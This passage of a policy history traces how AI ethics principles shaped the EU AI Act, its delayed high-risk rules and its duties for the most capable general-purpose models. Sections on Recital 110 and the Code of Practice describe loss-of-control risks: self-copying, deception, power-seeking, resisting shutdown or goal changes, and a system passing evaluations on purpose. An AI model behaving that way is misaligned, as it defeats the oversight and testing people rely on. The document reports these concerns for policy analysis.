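Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford philosopher of technology, argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that the AI field had copied the principles of medical ethics, but that AI developers mostly lacked the arrangements that make those principles work in medicine. Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health, owe patients a legal duty of care, and can lose their licence to work if they break the rules. They also have a long professional tradition and tested ways of turning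 principles into practice.

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), the German ethicist Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 guidelines. He argued that they lacked any means of enforcement and that companies could use them to persuade lawmakers that binding rules were unnecessary. He cited an experiment by Andrew McNamara and colleagues (2018), who gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers ethical dilemmas from software development. Some participants first saw the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, but it made no noticeable difference to their answers.

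In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its AI principles, and no regulator could object because the promise had never been law. Governments that sign the OECD text make what the OECD calls a political commitment and are expected to do their best to meet it. In 2024 the OECD reviewed its own text and concluded that governments were implementing it. In *Risk-agnostic approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD, called later OECD guidance "little more than a collection of broadly available information".

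None of this shows that principles prevented regulation. Showing that would require evidence of a law that some government would have passed without them. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators produced guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. That pattern fits Hagendorff's suspicion, but it also fits the simpler explanation that most governments weren't ready to legislate.

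Defenders of principles reply that the agreed wording is later used in laws. When the OECD announced its AI principles, it noted that many countries had based privacy laws on its earlier guidelines on personal data. The definition of AI is the easiest wording to look for in later laws, because it is long and unusual enough that a match is unlikely to be chance.

### Following the definition into law

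In 2019 OECD ministers defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for given human-defined objectives, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". On 1 January 2021, 19 months later, the United States enacted almost exactly these words in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2022). Congress also included the three steps, from perceiving to working out options, that ministers had cut from the experts' version, so American drafters had evidently read more than the adopted text. Slides from OECD (2022) still included the longer description.

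The American law coordinates research and does not require companies to make AI fair, transparent or safe. The EU's AI Act is a tougher test because its definition of AI determines who must comply. The OECD revised its definition on 8 November 2023, while EU negotiators were finishing the Act, and IAPP's *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023) reported at the time that the new version would inform the EU's. The final law's definition of an AI system, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, includes the phrase "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which is identical in the OECD's text.

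The OECD also borrowed from the EU. In 2023 it added "content" to its list of outputs to cover systems that generate text and images, a word the European Commission had already used in its 2021 draft of the AI Act. The EU, in turn, narrowed the definition it took from the OECD. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12* states the EU's aim of staying close to the work of international organisations, but excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Canada's draft AI law, quoted in *International definitions of AI*, took a different approach and named techniques such as neural networks and genetic algorithms.

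One change to the OECD's definition of an AI system matters for alignment. The 2019 version assumed that humans define a system's objectives, so it did not account for a machine that had learned the wrong ones. The revised version allows for "explicit or implicit objectives", and EU lawmakers explained in Recital 12 of the AI Act that a system's objectives may differ from the purpose its provider intended. This is close to the concern Wiener raised in 1960, although the OECD presented the edit as a clarification.

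The defenders are therefore right that a non-binding text can supply the wording of a law within a few years. But they have shown this only for the definition, which determines which systems a law covers and imposes no duties. A government can adopt it while ignoring all five principles. Mittelstadt and Hagendorff were asking whether a company could ever be punished for neglecting fairness or transparency. To answer them, a defender needs to show that a principle became a legal duty, and the best candidate is a set of guidelines that an EU expert group published six weeks before the OECD's ministers met.

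## Ethics guidelines as the basis of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. It had 52 members and was asked for two reports, one with ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI and one with advice for governments. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the aim was guidance developers could act on, because a company could easily use one more list of voluntary principles just for publicity. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at the University of Leuven in Belgium, coordinated the group for the Commission, so she knew its work from the inside and had some reason to defend it.

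The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The group started from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Floridi, a member of the group, had proposed much the same four with his colleagues the year before, plus a duty to do good, which the group argued over and left out. The group derived seven requirements from these principles and, for each, wrote questions that a developer could answer about a particular system. Clarke compared AI ethics documents with 50 principles he had compiled from 30 of them. The guidelines covered 37 of the 50, and by mid-2019 no other document had a respectable score.

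### Metzinger's complaint

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, another member, had the task of drafting red lines, uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He worked on them with Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online shop Zalando. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Members from industry pushed the group to delete the term "red lines", and the final text referred instead to concerns and tensions that developers should weigh.

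Companies supplied 23 of the group's 52 members and lobbying associations another three, while only four members were experts in ethics. Metzinger accused companies of "ethics washing", meaning that they kept an ethical debate going to delay or prevent laws. His accusation has some support, because the group had begun to discuss possible laws but stopped in November 2018 for fear that the guidelines would be late.

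Smuha replies that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and that expert groups have no power to make binding rules. This answers the complaint against the group, but Metzinger could make the same complaint about the Commission, which chose to ask for ethics first. Smuha also points out that the group adopted the text by consensus, so industry couldn't impose its views, and that every member signed although each had the right to publish a dissent. But a consensus rule also lets a determined minority block proposals, and industry only needed to block the red lines.

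Her best evidence is the group's second report, from June 2019, in which the same group, including its lobbyists, asked the Commission to consider compulsory traceability, auditability and advance checks for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. People who only wanted to prevent regulation would have been unlikely to sign that request.

In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud", but also the best text in the world on the subject.

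Metzinger also lost a section on long-term risks, including the risk that AI systems might become intelligent enough to act independently. This time other academics objected. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and Virginia Dignum, a researcher in AI ethics, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. Floridi (2021), in *The European Legislation on AI*, confirms that he strongly insisted on removing statements he considered non-scientific, such as those about artificial consciousness. Smuha recalls that members argued about general AI until the last hour of their last meeting. They settled on a footnote stating that some of them saw superintelligence as a possible long-term risk and many others thought this unrealistic. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shares Metzinger's disappointment, having helped him with text that the group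 rejected.

### From a checklist to a bill

In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose a law on AI within 100 days of becoming Commission president. The Commission took longer to propose the law, and first published a white paper, which sets out options before a bill, on 19 February 2020.

By then more than 350 organisations had tried out the group's questions. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports that they found existing law already reflected some of the seven requirements, but that in many industries no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. The Commission had learned from the trial of a voluntary checklist where a law would add something. This was nearly the opposite of what Metzinger feared, although the trial did take up the second half of 2019. Belfield notes that Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner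 in charge of digital policy, had also strongly indicated that the law would build on the group's work.

The white paper suggested compulsory requirements for high-risk AI only. Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes white paper on AI* (2020) lists the six subjects they would cover: training data, record-keeping, information about the system, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and remote identification of people by their bodies or faces.

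Metzinger complained again in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, a piece for Tagesspiegel Background that he wrote with Mark Coeckelbergh, a University of Vienna philosopher who also belonged to the group. They said the Commission had written the white paper without the group's direct input and left its members to read about it in the press. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". Yet they thought the white paper's strongest proposal was to make companies have their AI checked before selling it in Europe. They objected to checking only high-risk systems, because a company could then bring in anything not labeled high-risk.

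Besides the group's guidelines, the European Commission faced pressure from national leaders and the European Parliament. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) cites national leaders' calls for a clear definition of high-risk uses and an October 2020 Parliament resolution that came with the full text of a proposed law on ethical principles.

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the high-risk rules can't have been a response to the alarm about chatbots. Parliament and the member states added duties on general-purpose models during the later negotiations. Floridi wrote that the proposal "explicitly adopts" the group's guidelines, and the final law lists all seven of their requirements in its recitals. The law is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

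### Where the seven requirements went

An AI system can count as high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary, gives examples of high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. A system in a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, counts if it has a safety function and the product needs an outside check. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

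| Requirement in the guidelines, 2019 | Main duties for high-risk systems in the Act | What the Act weakened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to understand, overrule and stop the system (Article 14) | Only public bodies and some companies must assess the effect on people's rights before use |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Little |
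| Privacy and data governance | Quality rules for training and test data (Article 10) | Privacy itself stays mostly with older data-protection law |
| Transparency | Technical documentation, automatic logs and instructions for deployers (Articles 11 to 13) | People affected can demand an explanation only of certain decisions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data (Article 10) and access for disabled people (Article 16) | Diverse teams and consultation are voluntary |
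| Societal and environmental wellbeing | None | Left to voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Quality management (Article 17) and a check before sale (Article 43) | Providers mostly check themselves |

The Act's accountability requirements are much weaker than those in the guidelines. Under the guidelines, outsiders should be able to audit systems that affect people's rights. Under the Act, the maker of a hiring program assesses its own product, and among the listed high-risk uses only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Floridi had criticized the 2021 proposal for doing too little for people harmed by AI systems. Parliament and the member states then added a right to complain to a regulator, but left compensation to other laws.

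The guidelines also applied to every AI system, whereas the Act imposes these duties only on high-risk ones. A shop that uses AI to recommend shoes, for example, has none of these duties. Exempting shoe recommendations is easier to defend than exempting the social media feeds that Metzinger and Coeckelbergh worried about.

However, the Act restores some of the deleted red lines. It bans social scoring by companies as well as governments. It also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people. For systems that people could mistake for humans, it requires only that people be told they are dealing with a machine. It doesn't restrict autonomous weapons because it doesn't cover military systems.

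The two bans have applied since February 2025. In 2019, industry representatives kept the words "red lines" out of the voluntary guidelines. Within six years, companies and police forces faced fines or court cases over two of the four uses on Metzinger's list. If the guidelines were meant to prevent regulation, they failed, though they may have delayed it. Three months after the Commission's proposal, Metzinger told the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) that the basic European idea was exactly right.

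### Human oversight, from a question to a fine

The guidelines described three ways for people to supervise an AI system: being able to intervene in every decision, monitoring the system while it runs, or controlling whether and when to use it. The group thought the first was often neither possible nor desirable. In its checklist, the group asked developers whether they had provided a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely, and whether they had guarded against people relying on the system too much, but there was no penalty for answering no.

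In 2020 the white paper listed human oversight among its possible legal requirements. One example, quoted by Mondaq, was "the ability to intervene in real time and deactivate". Article 14 of the Act made human oversight a duty and included both items from the checklist. Providers must allow for a stop button or something similar, and must help the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer because a machine gave it.

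For example, the provider of a program that ranks job applicants must design it so that a recruiter can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the ranking correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the program. The employer must assign supervision to people with the training and authority to do it. If either company fails to comply, a national regulator can fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

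Mittelstadt and Hagendorff had doubted whether anyone would ever face consequences for ignoring an ethics principle. The Act makes human oversight a legal duty, with penalties for breaching it once it applies.

Under Article 14's human oversight rules, recruiters must be able to overrule a program's ranking of applicants, but they don't have to examine each application or occasionally disagree with the program. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An employer could appoint a well-trained supervisor who accepts every ranking, and a regulator would struggle to prove that the oversight was ineffective.

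Article 14 also does not specifically address Bostrom's worry about machines that have a reason to resist a stop button, though such a button is enough for a hiring program.

### What product-safety law supplied

The system for enforcing the high-risk rules came from EU product safety law, not from ethics. Since the 1980s the EU has regulated products such as toys and machines in roughly the same way. A law states in general terms what makes a product safe, and standards bodies work out the technical details. If a manufacturer follows the standards, its product is legally presumed to comply. Before sale, the manufacturer, or an outside assessor for riskier products, checks the product, and the manufacturer attaches the CE mark. National authorities can later inspect the product or order it off the market.

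The AI Act applies this method to software that ranks people. Some of its duties already applied to makers of medical devices, who had to manage risks and keep technical documentation. But Clifford Chance's *New legislation for AI in Europe* (2020) explains that product law did not address the risks of opaque algorithms, which might call for rules on transparency, human oversight and bias. The guidelines covered all three subjects.

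Much of what is new in the duties came from the ethicists and other members of the expert group, and the EU enforces those duties through product law. It used the kind of rules that govern medical devices as a substitute for the professional discipline that Mittelstadt thought AI lacked.

"Robust" and "effectively overseen" are vague, and a company can't be confident that it complies until standards bodies turn these terms into technical standards. Those bodies had long experience of measuring whether a machine's guard will keep fingers away from the blade, but much less of deciding when a recruiter is properly overseeing a computer program.

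### The delay of 2026

In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the first finished standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Many member states also missed their own August 2025 deadline for choosing the authorities that would enforce the Act, according to the head of an association of testing companies quoted in Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*.

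In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties. The new dates would depend on when standards and other support were ready, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

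The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the duties for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delays those for AI in regulated products by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The official reasons in the regulation are that standards and national authorities were late, which made complying a heavier burden than expected.

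Critics suspected other motives. Agustín Reyna of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, called the Commission's plan deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". A news report in *Council & Parliament agree to water down AI Act*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, traces the wider drive for simpler digital rules to businesses' complaints about competing with American and Asian rivals. By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU had only given itself more time.

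The official reasons for a delay are good ones. Without standards or regulators, companies would have had to guess what the law required, and often nobody could have told them whether they had guessed right. But late standards don't explain the amendment's other changes, which fit the complaints about red tape better. The amendment also softened a duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI, and moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the separate rules for machines.

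The EU tightened the Act in one place, adding a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Parliament and governments could evidently still agree on a new prohibition and put it into force within months when the harm was plain and needed no technical standard to define it.

The lag from the guidelines depends heavily on the stage.

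| Stage | Date | Time since the guidelines of 8 April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 21 April 2021 | 2 years |
| Adopted law | 13 June 2024 | 5 years 2 months |
| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 5 years 10 months |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, original date | 2 August 2026 | 7 years 4 months |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, new date | 2 December 2027 | 8 years 8 months |
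| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, new date | 2 August 2028 | 9 years 4 months |

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, five years after the 2019 ethics guidelines and 56 years after Parker's rules of 1968. If the EU keeps to its new dates, the high-risk rules will take effect for hiring software in 2027, eight years after the guidelines, and for medical devices in 2028, nine years after them.

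Some systems will be exempt for longer. For example, a company that lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring program before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers after that date without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design.

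## The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models

The EU's rules for the models behind chatbots have applied since August 2025, more than two years before its rules for hiring software are due to apply. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on the models behind chatbots. Legislators added one later, and its section on the most capable models uses some of the vocabulary of people who feared losing control of AI.

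The Commission had built its proposal around what each AI system is for. A program that ranks job applicants has a specific purpose, so a regulator can assess how much harm it could do in that role. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, answer questions or write advertisements, and OpenAI didn't have to say which of these it was for. A small company that turned GPT-3 into a hiring program would have had to meet the proposal's duties for high-risk systems, even though only OpenAI could properly examine the model.

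### What advocates asked for before ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute raised the problem within four months, in its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021). According to *Literature note on Future of Life*, the institute used an everyday harm as its example, pointing out that GPT-3 often wrote sentences linking Muslims to shootings, bombs and murder.

Governments first moved to leave general-purpose AI largely outside the Act. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, proposed a new article on such systems. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the explanation that they "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", which mattered because the Act's rules were organised by purpose. Risto Uuk, who heads the Future of Life Institute's European policy work, takes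 a kinder view. His *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026) calls the Slovenian text the earliest hint that the Council had seen the gap, but that text proposed to leave the gap open.

France took over the chair in 2022 and reversed course. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes a text of 13 May that covered general-purpose systems if customers might use them for high-risk purposes. The text gave the makers of those systems some of the duties that applied to high-risk systems.

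In the same month, the Future of Life Institute set out its own draft articles in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). It argued that one flaw in a general-purpose system could spread to hundreds of products, and that small European firms couldn't check the American models they were buying. It also mentioned a chatbot built on GPT-3 that had told a person to commit suicide. The institute wanted an outside assessor to check every general-purpose system before sale. The paper didn't mention extinction or superintelligence, although fear of both was part of why the institute was founded.

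This made it easier to find allies. In June 2022 Uuk argued for stronger rules with Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. In *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022), they called the existing draft article inadequate. A civil liberties group could support all of this without any view on whether machines might one day take over.

The companies objected early too. DataEthics' *US Big Tech Lobbied Against Generative AI as High Risk* reports that Google vice-president Marian Croak argued in April 2022 against applying the high-risk rules to general-purpose models. Microsoft said the Act needed no section on them. Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business influence in Brussels, counted at least 565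 meetings about the Act between members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and business interests. The count covers the whole Act, so it shows how much access companies had but not how much of it they used to discuss general-purpose models.

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under it, general-purpose systems would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements, but governments left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Governments had already been working on this text for a year, so ChatGPT's release was not the reason general-purpose AI got into the law, though it may well be why the rules became more demanding.

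### The MEPs' letter and Parliament's position

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. Twelve MEPs working on the Act replied on 17 April with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). The MEPs came from five political groups and included Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei.

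The MEPs shared some of the institute's concerns but rejected "some of its more alarmist statements". They promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", which developers can adapt to many uses. They also asked the presidents of the Commission and the United States to call a summit, and told AI laboratories to keep control of what they were building.

This is the best direct evidence that safety advocates influenced the law, because the legislators named the advocates' letter and then promised the rules. But the MEPs also cited the public's sudden access to powerful AI as a reason, and several parliamentary committees had already suggested amendments on general-purpose AI, according to the institute's own paper of May 2022. Axel Voss, one of the twelve, had proposed something close to the institute's definition.

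AI ethics researchers were asking for much the same thing. That April Timnit Gebru, who had co-written the 2018 study of face-analysis programs, helped lead a brief arguing that the Act must cover general-purpose AI. More than 50 people and organisations joined the effort, according to AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation, which supported the brief, warned against "being distracted by hype" in Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. Stix and Maas had recommended this kind of agreement, in which people back one measure for different reasons.

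Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note for the negotiators, explains how that position differed from the version the governments had agreed in the Council. The Council wanted to regulate general-purpose systems and have the Commission fill in the details later. Parliament wanted to regulate the models themselves, before anyone built them into a product, and to write the duties into the law. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, say the aim was to catch problems such as biased language early, whatever a customer later does with the model.

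Weatherbed reports in *OpenAI lobbied the EU to avoid harsher AI regulations* that the company had proposed changes to the Act that would have spared its systems strict safety and transparency duties, even though its leaders publicly supported regulation.

### Three governments object

In October 2023 the Council's negotiators suggested a compromise, described in a Council of the EU note of 17 October. Some requirements would apply to every foundation model, and more would apply to "very capable" ones. The note defined these as models whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and which people might not yet fully understand.

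France, Germany and Italy then tried to remove most of this. In a joint paper in November, they backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to a Reuters report in Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) adds that there would be no penalties at first. They argued that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", according to TechInformed. Their argument had some basis, since the Commission itself had taken this approach in 2021.

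The three governments also had companies to protect. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, openly lobbied for exemptions that would help Mistral, a French AI company. According to *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, lawmakers resisted the large American companies until June 2023, then gave way after Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha became involved. Wang thinks the smaller firms did better because their own governments listened to them and because they seemed more trustworthy to officials who wanted a European AI industry.

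In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute objected that codes of conduct were "weak substitutes for mandatory regulation."

A draft from the last fortnight of negotiations, dated 28 November, started the stricter tier at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training, with a second test based on having 10,000 business users in the EU. By 6 December, in *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), the negotiators had cut the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵, and taken business users out of the main test. They had also added a duty to attack one's own model in search of weaknesses, but had moved the duty to evaluate models from the rules for everyone to the stricter tier.

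The law became stricter for the few most capable models and more lenient for the rest. Wang's account explains the leniency much better than the strictness. The EU institutions reached a deal on 8 December after 36 hours of talks.

### How the threshold works

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of floating-point operations, which are simple calculations such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Engineers estimate the total for a language model by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.

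Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the limit. Doubling the amount of text would raise the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and put the model over the limit.

Above 10²⁵ operations the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it can "match or exceed" the most advanced models, as *Regulatory Markets* (2023) explains. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, which in the Act means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The steps are as follows:

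1. The company tells the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument.
4. The Commission may also add a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its panel of scientists, and it may change the number as technology improves.

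Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. The Council's October note acknowledged that the method came from "very recent research" on language models alone, and that models were becoming more efficient. A company with better methods can reach the same ability with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. Computing power is still attractive as a measure because a company can calculate it in advance. Abilities are harder to know early, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a copy of one of the Act's recitals, states that their full range may become clearer only after release.

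All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of their training material. Providers of free, open-source models have only the last two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. For models that do, every provider has four more:

- to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
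- to assess and reduce systemic risks;
- to report serious incidents;
- to protect the model against theft and hacking.

Evaluation should take place "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*.

### Recital 110 and the arguments of 2014

The Act describes systemic risk in the European Commission's *Recital 110*. Most of the description concerns accidents, weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination and false information, but some phrases come close to the older arguments about superintelligence. The drafters took those phrases nearly word for word from two international texts of autumn 2023: the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the G7 countries' code of conduct for AI companies, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published.

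| Wording in recital 110 | Where it came from | Nearest older argument |
|---|---|---|
| "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Bletchley Declaration | Wiener's and Bostrom's worry that a machine will pursue a purpose its makers did not want |
| Models "making copies of themselves" | G7 code | Omohundro's claim that most goals give a machine reason to keep itself running |
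| Models "training other models" | G7 code | Good's intelligence explosion |
| A chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city" | G7 code | Bostrom's human extinction, on a far smaller scale |

Observers disagreed about how far such phrases showed that governments accepted ideas about AI risk. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* took the G7 wording as tacit support for the view that AI might threaten humanity's existence. A commenter on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that funded early work on AI risk, noted that the Bletchley text did not go as far as warning of a machine takeover and graded it "maybe B+" (*The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*).

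The commenter's reading fits the recital better. The recital partly reflects Bostrom's premises about goals, power and control, but it leaves out his conclusion about extinction and the treacherous turn. Leaving out the treacherous turn is a serious omission for anyone who accepts his case, because the Act relies heavily on tests, which a dangerous system could pass on purpose. Adversarial testing helps somewhat, since a tester who is trying to provoke bad behaviour may catch a system that would pass an ordinary test, but the problem remains if the system can recognise adversarial tests too.

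Recital 110, like all recitals, creates no duties, but the EU also borrowed wording for the Act's binding rules. In October 2023 the Council's note referred to models "beyond" the state of the art. The Bletchley declaration of 1 and 2 November defined the models of concern as those that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones. The same words were in the EU's draft by 28 November and are now part of the legal test for systemic risk.

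### Advocates, ChatGPT or rivalry

Uuk argues that ChatGPT merely made a known problem "politically impossible to ignore". He has an interest in saying so because his institute wants credit for spotting the problem. The institute stated in the Bundestag lobby register's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024) that it wanted the Act to regulate general-purpose models, and the Act does regulate them.

But the presence of a rule that lobbyists requested doesn't show that they caused it, and the wording offers little evidence that they did. The institute's May 2022 definition of general-purpose AI closely resembles the Slovenian one of November 2021, down to the examples of speech recognition and translation, so here the lobbyists were copying the governments. The institute's main request in its May 2022 paper, an outside assessor, is not in the Act.

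Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's proposal, blames the timing of ChatGPT. In an interview quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he recalls "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios". According to the blog, politicians also wanted a law before their terms ended in spring 2024. Mazzini has a stake in this account too, because others rebuilt a law he had designed. But he and Uuk have opposing interests in how the story is told, so their agreement that ChatGPT created the urgency is a good reason to believe it.

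Rivalry between the institutions explains less. The Council and Parliament fought over whether the Commission or the law itself should set the details, but according to the Council's November note, both seemed to have "the same concerns and objectives". The quarrel did shape the law. Parliament and the three reluctant governments could both accept light duties for most models and heavier ones for a few.

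Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, argues nearly the opposite of what the advocates do. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) says that company leaders talked about extinction to draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination, and that this helped to water down the Act. Some of them did talk about extinction while their companies lobbied for weaker rules. But the strictest duties in the chapter fall on those companies, and the governments that tried to remove the duties argued that the danger lay in how people use AI, which is the opposite of an extinction argument.

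Advocates from both camps and the French government probably share the credit with ChatGPT. They got general-purpose AI into the draft before ChatGPT's release, which then made legislators willing to put firm duties on the models. The argument about losing control probably mattered most for the upper tier, which covers models based on their abilities, regardless of how they are used. Even there, its influence came largely through the diplomats' texts of autumn 2023. Nobody knows whether the EU would have written that tier without the Future of Life Institute.

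### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves the details of these duties to a voluntary code. By Uuk's count, nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting it under the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta privately told officials in early 2025 that the second draft was "regulatory overreach", and argues that the big companies succeeded in weakening the text.

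The final Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is much more explicit than recital 110 about loss of control. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that a company must always examine in its most capable models: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The Code's list of possible sources includes deception, as well as power-seeking and resistance to having one's goals changed, both of which Omohundro's chess robot would show.

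More than 20 companies signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is consistent with his 2014 warnings about AI. xAI must therefore show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

Signing the code of practice protects a company less than following an official technical standard would. Only a standard creates a legal presumption that the company complies with the Act, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write one for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. Companies that don't sign the code still have the same duties under the Act.

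The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, 11 years after *Superintelligence* and four years after the Future of Life Institute's first paper on the Act. The Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The EU postponed its high-risk rules in 2026 but kept this enforcement date.

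In July 2026 the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including a unit for the safety of the most capable models. It also had a panel of 60 independent scientists to warn it of systemic risks. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

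## The 2023 extinction statement and how governments responded

In September 2023, three months before negotiators agreed on the AI Act, Ursula von der Leyen spoke to the European Parliament about the "risk of extinction from AI". She was quoting a one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders had signed. The statement appeared on 30 May, eleven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind the first ChatGPT.

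### The pause letter

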